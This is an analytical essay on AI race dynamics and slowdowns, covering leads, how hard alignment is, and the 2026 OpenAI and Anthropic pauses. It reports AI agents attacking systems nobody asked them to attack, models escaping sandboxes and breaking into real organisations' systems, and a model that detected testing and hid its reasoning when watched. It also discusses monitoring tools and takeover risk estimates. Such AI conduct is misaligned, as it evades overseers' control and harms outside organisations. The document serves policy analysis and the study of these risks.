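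*Counter considerations on AI arms races* separates three claims that people often treat as one. The first is that AI could in principle give a country a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to overcome any opposition. The second is that it would be good for the United States to get this advantage first. The third is that the United States can get it, and soon enough to justify the investment. Someone could accept that such an advantage is possible and still doubt that any country should have it. Rejecting an uneven slowdown on these grounds also requires believing that a few months' delay would change which country gets the advantage.

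Anthropic describes the competition as ongoing and says that calling it a "race" wrongly suggests a finish line after which one side has won for good. In an ongoing contest, a country with more chips could usually recover from losing a few months. The loss would be disastrous only if AI brought a decisive advantage during those months.

An American lead has dangers too. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* criticises Amodei for ignoring the security dilemma, in which one country's defensive steps look like aggression to another and start an arms race. Kumari reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, named two main risks from AI: humans losing control of it, and too much power ending up with one person or company. A company with a decisive lead would pose the second risk wherever it was based, even in a democracy.

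### The case for counting only delay

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has studied AI risk for more than two decades, think it makes almost no difference which developer leads. As Carlsmith reports their view, people at the current level of human intelligence can't make superintelligence safe. Yudkowsky and Soares would stop its development, use the time to make people more intelligent, and leave the alignment problem to those people. Carlsmith expects this to take more than a decade if it relies on changes to biological brains.

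If they are right, a developer can't avoid disaster by being careful, because nobody yet knows what a careful developer should do. A lead wouldn't help either, because the leader could stop for six months just short of the dangerous level, work hard, and still be almost as far from a solution. Losing the lead wouldn't reduce safety, and each month before anyone builds a dangerous system is another month in which everyone is alive and could still agree to stop.

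In 2025, Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a treaty to halt progress towards superintelligence, focusing on a scenario in which the United States and China both choose to join. Such a treaty would delay frontier AI development for years without necessarily changing who is ahead. Its supporters could still disagree about a slowdown in the United States alone. Some might oppose it for fear that the work would move somewhere harder to reach, while others might welcome it as a first step.

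If MIRI is right to be pessimistic about alignment, the main objection to an uneven slowdown, that it wastes months the leader needs for safety work, no longer applies. But a lead might still help bring about the halt. Anthropic believes the United States is most likely to have productive safety talks with China when it is far ahead. If that is true, even someone who thinks leads are useless for alignment has a reason to want the United States to keep its lead until the talks are over.

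A developer might also slow down for reasons unrelated to how much this delays dangerous AI. Carlsmith uses "dropping out of the race" to describe a developer slowing so much that it knowingly falls behind. It might do this because it refuses to be the one that destroys humanity, even if someone else will. It might also want to slightly reduce the pressure on others, or to act as it hopes every developer in its position would. It could keep publishing safety research, and would have more staff and chips for it.

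### How hard alignment is

Much of the disagreement between these positions depends on how much work it takes to make a dangerous system safe. Comparing the four-month rule with no rule in the two-company example shows this. The follower is due in month 30 either way. The table assumes for now that only work in the late period helps.

| Careful work needed | Early delay of 4 months, 2-month lead left | No early delay, 6-month lead left | Better option |
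|---|---|---|---|
| 6 weeks | The leader can finish 2 weeks before the follower arrives | The leader can finish 4½ months before the follower arrives | Close, if the leader does the work either way |
| 5 months | The leader runs out of time | The leader can finish in month 29, if it stops for long enough | Keeping the lead |
| 3 years | Nobody finishes, and dangerous AI arrives between months 28 and 30 | Nobody finishes, and dangerous AI arrives between months 24 and 30 | The early delay |

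If a six-week pause is enough, either lead is long enough. The leader has to be willing to stop for six weeks with a rival two months behind, but Anthropic's recent delay of pretraining suggests that at least one company might. A developer's character also matters most in this case, because its success depends only on whether it chooses to be careful. The follower still arrives in month 30, so it has to be careful too, copy the leader's methods, or face defences that the leader has built by then. A six-month lead gives the leader four more months to build those defences than a two-month lead does.

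If five months of work are needed, the lead decides the outcome, and the rule has left the leader with a lead of only two months. The leader can make up the other three only if each of the four early months was worth at least three-quarters of a late one.

If the work takes three years, both leads are far too short. Even if the leader stops just short of dangerous AI, it can't finish the work before the follower reaches the same point. The rule gains four months if the leader would otherwise have pressed on in month 24, and nothing if the leader would have waited as long as it could. The frontier-delay view is strongest under this assumption, but four months also achieve the least by themselves, because they are only a ninth of the time required.

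Nobody knows which of these assumptions is right, so a decision has to allow for all of them. Suppose, again with invented figures, that there is a 20% chance the work takes weeks, a 30% chance it takes months, and a 50% chance it takes years. Suppose also that a leader with six months has a 40% chance of stopping for five of them, and that its success would protect everyone from the follower. In 12% of cases (0.3 × 0.4), keeping the lead then prevents a catastrophe that the four-month rule would not.

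The rule can match this only through what people do with the four extra months. A long slowdown that bound everyone would help whenever alignment work takes months or years, which is 80% of cases, so the four months would have to make such a slowdown 15 percentage points more likely. If the leader has only a 10% chance of stopping, an increase of 4 points would be enough. Someone who thinks alignment will probably take years may still want to keep the lead if they trust the leader to use it and doubt that a short delay would lead to a longer one.

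### Greenblatt's estimates

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt read Amodei's essay *The Adolescence of Technology* as implying that Anthropic could manage the risk if it were the leading company and had a small buffer of time to be careful. In response, he estimated that even if Anthropic had a three-month lead, which he considers an optimistic case, the chance of an AI takeover would be perhaps around 20%. He puts the overall chance of a takeover by misaligned AI at about 40%. He expects the risk to be substantially lower with a lead of two or three years spent well on safety, but he gives no figure and doesn't think such a lead is likely.

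These are personal judgments, not based on a model or data. They also don't show how much a lead reduces the risk. As one reader pointed out in reply, 20% is the total risk in that situation, not the difference in risk between Anthropic being three months ahead and three months behind.

The dispute about uneven slowdowns depends on that gap. Suppose that the risk fell from 20% with a three-month lead to 10% with a lead of two and a half years. The 10% figure is invented. On average, each extra month of lead would then reduce the risk by less than 0.4 percentage points, and losing four months would raise it by about 1.5 points. If the first few months of work are the most useful, the increase would be larger for a leader that has only a few months' lead.

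Greenblatt is pessimistic mostly because he expects fast progress. He thinks that once AI systems do AI research, they could quickly become so much more capable than humans that current methods of controlling them would fail. The main hope is that AI systems will also do the safety research. Carlsmith puts great weight on this because human alignment researchers are scarce and slow. If AI could do three years' worth of human work in five months, a problem in the last row of the table would move to the middle row, and a six-month lead would be worth having.

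The same speed-up could make a lead harder to use. A country with far more chips than its rival could match the rival's compute for capabilities and use the rest for safety. Greenblatt thinks this would help, but warns that progress might be so fast by then that cutting the compute for capabilities to a fifth or a tenth would give little extra time.

### Whether a lead lasts

Keeping a lead makes sense only if it survives until it is needed. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, examines a related idea, which he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice": a country should put off safety rules until it has won the AI race. Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, argues that this plan depends on three assumptions:

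- *Durable lead*: a burst of speed without regulation produces a technological gap that rivals can't soon close.
- *Low drag*: safety rules cost enough time to matter, so a country goes noticeably faster without them.
- *Net security benefit*: being first makes a country safer by more than hasty, lightly governed deployment endangers it.

He cites the narrowing gap between American and Chinese models as evidence against durable leads. On a popular ranking based on users' votes, the best American model's advantage fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. On a standard mathematics test, the gap shrank from 24.3 percentage points to 1.6 during 2024. The gaps narrowed even though the United States had about ten times as much AI computing infrastructure and attracted $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024, compared with China's $9.3 billion.

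Those figures are almost two years old, and differences in test scores are a poor measure of how long a lead is. The American lead is still about seven months, close to its average since 2023, so it has lasted longer than Abiri's percentages suggest. But American companies have not lengthened it, despite their much larger resources.

They may do better in future. Parrack argues that compute becomes more valuable as AI improves, because a country with more chips can run more AI researchers and experiments at once, and more AI workers in its economy and, if necessary, its armed forces. Anthropic cites an analysis that found Huawei, China's main chip designer, would produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. The models themselves are less secure. Greenblatt believes the most capable adversaries could easily steal them from American companies today, and doubts that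 either country can keep a meaningful lead unless security improves greatly.

Abiri's argument is weaker against using a lead for safety. Winning first and regulating later requires a lead that lasts indefinitely, but a developer that plans to use its lead for safety needs it only once. If leads are short-lived, the developer has a reason to use its lead sooner. Abiri's argument is stronger against the national-security case, which aims to keep certain capabilities out of an authoritarian government's hands. Even in Anthropic's hopeful scenario, China has 2028-level capabilities by 2029 or 2030.

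The other two assumptions don't apply as well to pacing. Abiri rejects the idea that ordinary regulation slows companies much, and reports that some find clear rules make development easier. But pacing is meant to slow development. A safety rule that didn't delay the leader wouldn't reduce its lead, and there would be no dispute about it. Whether being first makes a country safer again depends on alignment, because a country gains little from being first to build a system it can't control.

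### Whether the leaders are careful

Amodei says that American companies are "carefully preventing" alignment risks, but in the same essay he gives the attack by OpenAI's agents as one of his two main reasons for slowing down. He describes the agents as "a fanatically devoted collective" that attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. This attack, the most serious known case of AI agents escaping control, happened at a leading American developer.

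This weakens the claim that an American lead puts careful developers ahead, but it doesn't show that Chinese developers are safer. American companies have the most capable agents, so they would be the first to have such accidents, and they may also be more willing to disclose them. Mowshowitz makes a related complaint about Amodei's November essay, which opens with how well AI could turn out if everyone does their jobs. He objects that Amodei asserts this without really arguing for it.

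If the leader is the less careful of two developers, the argument for keeping its lead can become an argument against it. If the risks in Carlsmith's example were swapped, the leader would have a 60% chance of causing extinction and its rival 50%. The leader would then have to weigh an extra 10 percentage points of extinction risk against its preference for a world that it runs. Some people would still choose the leader, because they fear permanent dictatorship almost as much as extinction. They would be giving up safety to avoid dictatorship, so they shouldn't claim that the lead protects against both dictatorship and extinction.

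If one American company overtakes another for the lead in AI, the US government can still regulate and inspect the new leader. An uneven slowdown that only changes which American company leads is therefore much less risky than one that moves the lead abroad, unless the new leader is far more reckless than the old one.

### When slowing down does harm

Delay has drawbacks even if it slows every developer equally. Carlsmith first discusses the drawbacks of living longer without safe superintelligence, which might cure diseases and reduce other dangers. He puts the yearly risk of death at about 0.75% for the average person alive today, and humanity's yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at 0.1%. An ideal slowdown is worthwhile only if each year of it reduces the risk from AI by more than those amounts.

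By the same calculation, a four-month delay would have to reduce the risk from AI by only a quarter of a percentage point to be justified for people alive today, or by a thirtieth of a point if only humanity's survival counts. Carlsmith thinks the first few years of slowing down would easily meet this standard, though decades of it might not. He contrasts his view with that of the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who uses a higher death rate and concludes that people alive today would gain from a delay of a few years at most. On both accounts, the case for delay depends on how fast the risk falls during it, so even a 99% risk doesn't justify waiting if waiting does nothing to lower it.

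So a short slowdown has little downside in this sense, but a four-month delay would still fail the test if nobody used the time. Believing that alignment is very hard doesn't strengthen the case for a short slowdown. If the problem takes decades to solve, four months of ordinary research may barely lower the risk, and the delay would be justified only if it led to a longer one.

The more serious harms come from real slowdowns, which are never even. A country that regulates its own companies may give up ground to an authoritarian one that doesn't. Carlsmith thinks that people worried about AI safety have been too unwilling to admit this. He suggests that some of them doubt permanent dictatorship could be nearly as bad as extinction, while others think humans are so unlikely to control a superintelligence that it doesn't matter who tries. He isn't convinced that either belief justifies dismissing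 the danger.

A delay also loses much of its value if the frontier moves to developers that nobody can inspect. How soon this could happen depends on their compute. Carlsmith cites an estimate that better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a project with a tenth of the leader's compute would take a little over two years to catch up with a leader that had stopped, and one with a hundredth would take about four and a half. Progress might be slower during a pause, when fewer people are working on AI, or faster if AI is doing the research.

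Small hidden projects are thus no great threat during a four-month slowdown, when the main concern is the nearest follower with plenty of chips. Hidden projects become a threat in a pause of several years, which is what people who think alignment is very hard want. Carlsmith thinks a broad coalition controlling compute could probably hold back dangerous systems for at least a few years, but he doubts it could do so for decades, because it is so hard to check that nobody is secretly improving algorithms.

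He lists other ways restraint could backfire. A badly designed slowdown could turn the public against later ones without making anything safer. It could also end in a rebound. His greatest worry is that restraint might concentrate power, for instance if countries merged their AI projects into one, or if one country used military superiority to make the others stop.

This worry applies least to a company that slows down alone, because doing so requires no power over anyone else. It applies more to the strategy of building a large lead and using it later to slow down, because a developer or government that races far ahead gains a great deal of power before it restrains itself, and it may never do so.

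Carlsmith would rather have rules that people keep adjusting than a single long pause. He thinks it may make sense to change how much safety work developers must do before taking the next step if projects outside the rules are catching up. A six-month lead might justify three months of extra testing, but a three-week lead might not.

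## How rivals and governments respond when a leader slows

In the calculations so far, a leader's slowdown affects its rivals only by leaving them less to copy. In practice, a rival may also conclude that the danger is real and slow down too, or it may hire the leader's frustrated engineers and speed up. Governments may press everyone to match the leader, or they may turn against slowing down altogether.

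The follower loses *d* months because it has less to copy, and it may also choose to delay itself by *m* months in response to the leader's slowdown. If it speeds up instead, *m* is negative. The leader's remaining margin is then *L* + *d* + *m* − *s*. The table applies this formula to the four-month rule, with a six-month lead and *d* at zero.

| Follower's response | *m* | Follower reaches the dangerous level | Frontier delay | Who is ahead |
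|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the slowdown in full | 4 | Month 34 | 4 months | Leader, by 6 months |
| Matches half of it | 2 | Month 32 | 4 months | Leader, by 4 months |
| Carries on as before | 0 | Month 30 | 4 months | Leader, by 2 months |
| Seizes the chance and gains three months | −3 | Month 27 | 3 months | Follower, by 1 month |

The same rule can cost the leader nothing or cost it first place, depending on what the follower decides.

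### A pause as a signal

The commenter who doubted in 2023 that anyone else would have scaled up language models without OpenAI also objected to Stein-Perlman's post. He thought the political effects of a drastic step could matter more than its effect on anyone's timetable. He cited Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks who had begun to warn the public about AI. Their warnings hardly slowed research, but he believed they had changed the minds of many researchers and governments. They had also made him look harder at safety work.

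A company that gave up its lead would be sending a *costly signal*, a sacrifice it wouldn't make unless it believed its own warnings. Companies that warn about AI while building it have to explain why they are building it, and more warnings don't help. The commenter applied the same reasoning to a national moratorium, arguing that other countries are more likely to listen to a government that has already accepted a loss. He thought the case against a shutdown was less clear than Stein-Perlman made it look, but he didn't claim that a shutdown would be a good idea.

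Stein-Perlman writes that some slowdowns make later ones more likely, while others make them less likely. He also expects a company that slows alone to become irrelevant and lose its ability to slow the frontier later. If he is right, a company can send a signal by slowing only once, and the signal achieves nothing if nobody is ready to act on it. Another participant in the early debates thought that governments and companies would be far more willing to slow down after "warning shots", accidents that make the danger plain, and concluded that it was better to leave work on slowing down until later.

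Slowing down as a signal can be worthwhile even if it makes a joint slowdown only a little more likely. In the earlier example, where an early month is worth 0.3 of a late one and a saved month 0.7, slowing for four months now loses a net 1.6 late months. Suppose that a joint slowdown by all the leading developers would be worth 24 late months. The leader's slowdown would then make up for its loss if it made the joint slowdown about seven percentage points more likely. A backlash that made the joint slowdown seven points less likely would double the loss. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows how to estimate the real ones, which is one reason the argument has lasted.

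### The pauses of 2026

There had been warning shots by the summer of 2026, and two leading companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, paused some of their work. The fullest account of the first pauses is OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August. For Anthropic, the main sources are its post of 31 August and Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) covers the end of OpenAI's September pause.

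| Month | Company | What stopped | For how long | What went on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July | OpenAI | Frontier models in its research clusters that could run code or reach the internet | OpenAI soon restored a restricted way to run code, then cleared other work case by case | Work without such tools |
| August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Two weeks | Smaller training runs and evaluations |
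| August | OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Still on hold on 18 August, after the two-week pause | The same |
| August | Anthropic | Outside cyber evaluations and riskier training environments | Several weeks, with most work resumed by 1 September | The rest of its AI work |
| September | OpenAI | Training of its most capable models | At most 11 days, until 1 October | Work on less capable models |

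OpenAI's August pauses were prompted by the attack on Hugging Face and by concerns about Astra, an unreleased model. On 7 August, OpenAI decided that Astra might have reached the "critical" level of cyber capability, the highest risk tier in its safety policy. It stopped all Astra work that didn't meet stricter security rules. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that no frontier company had publicly slowed a model over cyber risks before. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 16 days after it announced the two-week pause.

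The September pause followed another escape on 20 September, when a research model in training got past OpenAI's internet restrictions, according to the Press Trust of India. OpenAI used the pause to have teams of AI agents attack its defences and to fix the flaws they found, then resumed training without internet access. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that the company had also shelved the October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its set limits in internal tests.

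OpenAI says that the security work brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Some of the burden is permanent, because its new monitoring takes about a fifth as much computing power as the model activity it watches. But the pauses were a weak signal, because they were short, covered only part of the work, and were followed almost at once by a major release. Andrew Freedman, who runs the safety non-profit Fathom, argued in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) that pausing also benefited OpenAI, because more of its researchers would have left otherwise. Some politicians saw no sacrifice. Alex Bores, a member of the New York state legislature, pointed out that OpenAI had worked to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits, as Axios reported in September.

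### How other companies reacted

OpenAI's disclosure of the July attack changed a rival's behaviour more than its pauses did. After the disclosure, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own evaluations, according to *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic found three cases, and later a fourth, in which its Claude models had reached the internet and broken into the systems of real organisations. It then paused part of its work.

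Anthropic didn't present its partial pause as following OpenAI's. On 14 August, four days before OpenAI announced its pause, Anthropic said that its most capable models needed no pause as long as it kept to the safeguards in a 186-page report. Its partial pause was probably already under way, since it later said that the pause had lasted several weeks. Each company stopped work after accidents involving its own models, and neither is known to have stopped because the other had. Nobody has reported a Chinese developer doing the same.

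The companies adopted similar safeguards. OpenAI built a system that alerts staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour and pauses the work if they can't resolve the alert within another 30 minutes. Anthropic said it had built a similar tool, which blocks attempts to escape a test environment and ends the task (Fortune, 2026).

In September Sam Altman matched Amodei's promise on access for outside evaluators. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said that the direction was right but the details still needed work. Rivals were quick to match, at least in words, a step that would barely slow them down, but they have not yet matched a pause.

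Rosenbacke and colleagues would build on such steps. They examined 50 older safety and accountability mechanisms, such as stock exchanges' automatic trading halts, and found that almost all began with a single rule that one party adopted without waiting for the others. This supports the idea that somebody has to go first, but a list of mechanisms that spread leaves out the ones nobody copied, so it can't show how often going first works. Rosenbacke and colleagues also don't ask any company to slow down. They want companies to start by publishing who can stop a decision, which gives rivals much less to exploit than a slowdown would.

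### Whether a rival took the lead

The pauses were too short to show up in the usual rankings. At the frontier's typical pace on Epoch's index, a two-week pause sets a developer back by roughly half a point, a gap Epoch would count as a tie. Even the six-week delay that Anthropic announced in November equals only 1.6 points.

First place did change hands among American companies. On 7 September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 were tied at 53 on the Artificial Analysis index, according to that firm's announcement of a new version of the index. By 29 September Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58. Anthropic had released it on 22 September, two days after the escape at OpenAI, so OpenAI's September pause can't explain the result. The August pause might have set OpenAI back a little, but Anthropic had stopped some of its own work that month. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra may have mattered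 more, if that model would have scored higher than Opus 5.5.

China did not take the lead. In late September the best Chinese score on the same index was 46.3, according to Xiaomi, which built the model. That was almost 12 points behind Opus 5.5, and by late November the gap was 18 points. If Artificial Analysis kept the same tests throughout, the American lead grew in the two months after the pauses. The LiveBench scores from October suggested the opposite.

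The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pausing, because the US government also tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies, and American companies made distillation harder. Both changes would hold Chinese developers back whether or not anyone paused. The models released in September and October also relied mostly on earlier training. The size of the lead already implied that a leader could stop some training for two weeks without falling behind a foreign rival. The comparison is good evidence for this, but it provides almost no evidence about the effects of a six-month pause.

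### Washington's answer

Bessent claimed that the United States can't pause "because the Chinese won't pause", and added that if China pulled ahead in AI, "then nothing else matters". In the Council on Foreign Relations podcast episode *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, Graylin calls the prediction that China won't pause "complete BS" and one of the biggest misunderstandings about AI in the two countries. The prediction hasn't had a real test, because no American slowdown has been long enough or official enough to make the Chinese government decide whether to match it.

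Even if Bessent is right about China, his conclusion doesn't follow for short pauses. A country can slow down and stay ahead of a rival that never slows, as long as the delay is shorter than its lead, which is the limit Amodei states. OpenAI stopped training its best models for several days in September, and the United States stayed ahead.

By late July, Bessent's own government had already spent two months restricting releases of American frontier models (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Anthropic had to suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full launch of GPT-5.6. These measures limited who could use finished models but left companies free to train new ones, so they probably had little effect on the lead. But they show that the administration accepts some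 delays when it sees a security reason for them.

The employees who signed the July letter wanted help with something more ambitious. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that they wanted the option of a pause, with a third party to support it, but not a pause yet. Washington instead gave them the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed on 29 September. The Associated Press reported it as an agreement to "self-police". The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. None of these provisions limits how fast a company may go.

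Politicians also have a financial reason to resist. Roughly 40% of the American stock market depends on expectations about AI, as Axios noted in July, and chipmakers' shares fell by as much as 7% after the September calls to slow down, according to NDTV Profit's *China Differs On Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call*. An industry-wide slowdown threatens demand for chips, unlike a short delay at one company.

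### Beijing's answer

On 14 September 2026, a Reuters reporter asked the Chinese Foreign Ministry about the calls by Amodei, Altman and Musk. The ministry's spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, replied in three sentences that AI matters to all humanity, that all parties should promote its "open and inclusive development", and that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would hamper global governance (Chinese Foreign Ministry, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on September 14, 2026*, 2026). He did not say whether China would slow down. The reporter had also mentioned Amodei's argument that a Chinese lead would endanger the United States, and Guo may have been objecting mainly to that.

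The Global Times, a state-backed newspaper, was blunter, calling Amodei's proposal a "Cold War playbook". Its commentary accused American companies of wanting to slow Chinese AI through technological barriers and control of the rules, according to The Insider's *Китай обвинил ИИ-компании США в разжигании конфронтации*, a Russian-language report based on the Washington Post's coverage. The Insider also links the proposal to an article by Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, who complained that some countries invoke national security to keep advanced technology from others. Chen's article appeared on the same weekend as Amodei's essay, so he may well have written it beforehand. The passage The Insider quotes is about export restrictions and doesn't mention slowing down.

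The Chinese reaction shows how a signal of restraint can fail. A sacrifice persuades only if the audience can't easily explain it another way, and Amodei gave Chinese officials another explanation by combining his call for restraint with tighter chip controls. A slowdown that binds both countries equally also preserves the American lead, so the follower has reason to suspect the leader's motives. A leader that slowed down alone would be harder to accuse of protecting its lead, because that lead would shrink. The American companies mostly asked for joint restraint and paused only briefly themselves, so China's response in 2026 is a poor test of whether a large sacrifice by the leader would persuade anyone.

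US and Chinese negotiators nonetheless discussed AI during trade consultations and had "candid, in-depth and constructive exchanges", according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), published on 21 September. After President Xi Jinping's state visit later that week, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). China did not adopt the name, but a spokesperson said that it respected the American choice of term and that the two sides could seek consensus as AI advanced, according to Global Times' *China respects US choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026).

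On 28 September Guo said that China was willing to continue exchanges through the dialogue, though he wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI (Xinhua, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026). His remarks were much warmer than his answer two weeks earlier. The companies' pauses are unlikely to explain the change, because the talks had begun before OpenAI made its September pause public, and a summit gives both governments plenty of other reasons to be polite.

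In November, before Trump's next meeting with Xi, Bessent said the dialogue would continue in Shenzhen. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* lists the dialogue's aims as preventing misunderstandings, sharing good practice in testing advanced models, keeping human judgment in control, and setting up a direct channel for warnings about serious incidents. The aims do not include a limit on the speed of AI development. Shared testing methods and incident reports could still help with such a limit later, because each country would need some way to know what the other was building.

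### A lead that never feels large enough

In a clip played on a podcast from the think tank Brookings, Bessent calls the United States the world's leader in AI, says that China is "trailing substantially", and argues that the United States has to keep its lead. If that argument rules out a pause even when the lead is substantial, it would seem to rule one out for a lead of any size.

Qian's explanation is that people want a large enough lead to feel safe from China, and that how safe they feel depends on their beliefs about the country as a whole, not on the measured gap. Qian calls these beliefs the "but China" bundle. Some concern inputs to AI, such as talent, electricity and data. Others concern outputs, such as commercial products and the worldwide use of Chinese open-weight models. Someone who hears that American models are seven months ahead can always reply that China is stronger in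 some other area, so the United States must not lose its one advantage.

Qian thinks many of these beliefs rest on mistakes. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and more power can't make up for missing chips. China's advantage in data is also doubtful. Chinese makes up only about 1.1% of web content, large platforms such as WeChat block outside crawlers, and Chinese companies have little reason to share data with each other. In Qian's view, people mistake Beijing's stated ambitions for achievements, its resources for usable capabilities, and a few striking cases for the whole industry. DeepSeek's success was such a shock that many Americans still expect another surprise.

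Some of this fear is reasonable. Tests miss things, estimates of the lead vary by several months, and being overtaken could be very harmful, so a careful government would want some margin for error. Better measurement makes that margin smaller. But a government that worries about China's power stations can't ease that worry by building a better model, however far ahead the model is.

Qian warns that the advice to "get ahead first", through export controls and defences against distillation, will become a permanent argument against regulating the speed of AI. In the earlier break-even calculation, this means *p* is low for a national lead. Suppose the lead has an 80% chance of lasting until the late period, but only a 20% chance that the government will then judge it large enough to allow a slowdown. That makes *p* 0.16, so slowing down now is the better choice even if an early month of slowdown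 is worth only a fifth of a late one.

Widening the lead can also make others less willing to slow down. Chinese officials and state media already treat chip controls as proof that American talk of safety is a cover for containing China. Anthropic expects the opposite, that China will negotiate more seriously when it is far behind. Events in September partly fit both views, because China complained about the controls but still agreed to talks. It has not agreed to slow down.

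The advice to build a lead before slowing down would be more credible if those who give it said how large a lead they would need before they started to slow. Without a figure, a government can widen its lead every year and still put off slowing down. Bessent has not given one. Anthropic has come closest, with its goal of a 12-to-24-month lead by 2028, but it wants that lead for national security as well as for safety work.

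## Which measures cost the leader most, and which preserve its margin

Some kinds of slowdown require a larger lead than others. A delay to one training run, a cap on research computing and a longer wait before release have very different effects on the leader's margin, and the longer wait may even increase it.

### One company's voluntary pause

A company that pauses alone often delays the frontier by much less than its margin over the next company. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives the AI Futures Project's estimates for the steps Anthropic announced in November. In the group's model, Anthropic delays dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days if it postpones pretraining by six weeks but continues its research. The delay is short because researchers can use what they learn from experiments during those six weeks in the later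 run. The group thinks its model understates the delay slightly.

Anthropic's 14-day wait before it uses a new model for research applies to every new model. If Anthropic kept to it while AI took over AI research, the wait would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks and AI able to do nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks.

The six-week delay is therefore commercially expensive, but Anthropic's research hardly falls behind. For the same reason, the delay does little to postpone dangerous AI. A pause on all capability research would hurt the company more and delay the frontier more.

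The company also decides when a voluntary pause ends. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* describes what happened after OpenAI's August pause. Safety testers found that Astra detected about half the time that it was being tested, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told someone was reading it. They told OpenAI they couldn't determine whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway.

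### Rules for every developer in one country

A national rule leaves the order of domestic companies alone and uses up the country's lead instead. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, set out four such rules for the AI Futures Project:

- *A temporary pause.* Companies may not improve their best models, including those they keep in-house. The government could enforce this by making them spend all their compute on serving customers.
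- *Compute minimums.* Companies must spend, for example, at least 70% of their compute on serving customers and 25% on safety research, which leaves 5% for making models more capable.
- *A lag on research models.* Companies may use a model for AI research only if it finished training some time ago, perhaps nine months.
- *A risk ceiling.* Outside assessors estimate how dangerous each company's work is, and the government sets a limit, such as a 1% existential risk per month.

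The group would start with the simplest rule and move towards those that are harder to run, choosing either the compute minimums or the lag. Under the compute minimums, companies would have to publish nearly all the code and results of their safety research. Auditors then wouldn't have to judge what counts as safety research, because a company that passed off capability work as safety work would have to publish it for its rivals to use. The government would keep measuring capabilities and adjust the minimums.

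Gan sets up his model with the group's worked example, which covers the period from automated machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. By the group's own judgment, this period would last 18 months at full speed and carry a 75% chance of catastrophe, which a risk ceiling would cut to about 40%.

Amodei's proposed waiting period of 60 to 90 days is a shorter version of the lag. Lifland estimates that it would delay full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI able to do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. The estimate generously assumes that the law starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. With an American lead of six to nine months, a loss of five months would be serious but would not put China ahead. Amodei would let a government agency lengthen the wait substantially.

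If a waiting period restricts only the developer's own use of a new model for research, a foreign rival could benefit from it. The developer could release the model to the public immediately, and the rival could then use it for research before the developer was allowed to. Lawmakers could prevent this by delaying public release for as long as internal use.

Lifland supports the waiting period but thinks it is far too weak, because making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. No national rule can provide that when the lead is less than a year. He sees domestic rules mainly as a way to start before an international deal.

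### Caps on research compute

A government can also slow research by limiting the chips that companies use for it. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models how much this would slow the growth of an AI system's *time horizon*, which is the length of task it can complete, measured by how long the task takes a person. In the paper's model, the horizon depends on training compute and on algorithms, and companies find better algorithms by spending compute on experiments. If the growth rate of compute halves, so does the growth rate of the time horizon. Horizons that had doubled every four months would double every eight.

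The model excludes the possibility that AI could improve its own software ever faster without more chips. Many people want to slow AI because they fear this. If it happened, a cap on compute would achieve less than the rule predicts.

A one-off cut shortens the lead by a more limited amount. On IFP's figures, each halving of the leader's compute takes three and a quarter months off the lead. If American companies gave up three-quarters of their compute, their compute advantage would fall from 16:1 to 4:1, and their lead before copying would fall from 13 months to six and a half. Copying would then leave just over three months if it always halves the lead, or nothing if it always removes six and a half months. ChinaTalk concludes that such restrictions would remove a chunk of the lead but probably not all of it, which seems right for cuts of about half but doubtful for much deeper ones.

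### Parrack's case for a cap

Parrack, who writes for the research organisation Forethought, argues that the United States can accept a cap on research because of its nine-to-one advantage in compute. He estimates that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times as much compute as a Chinese counterpart.

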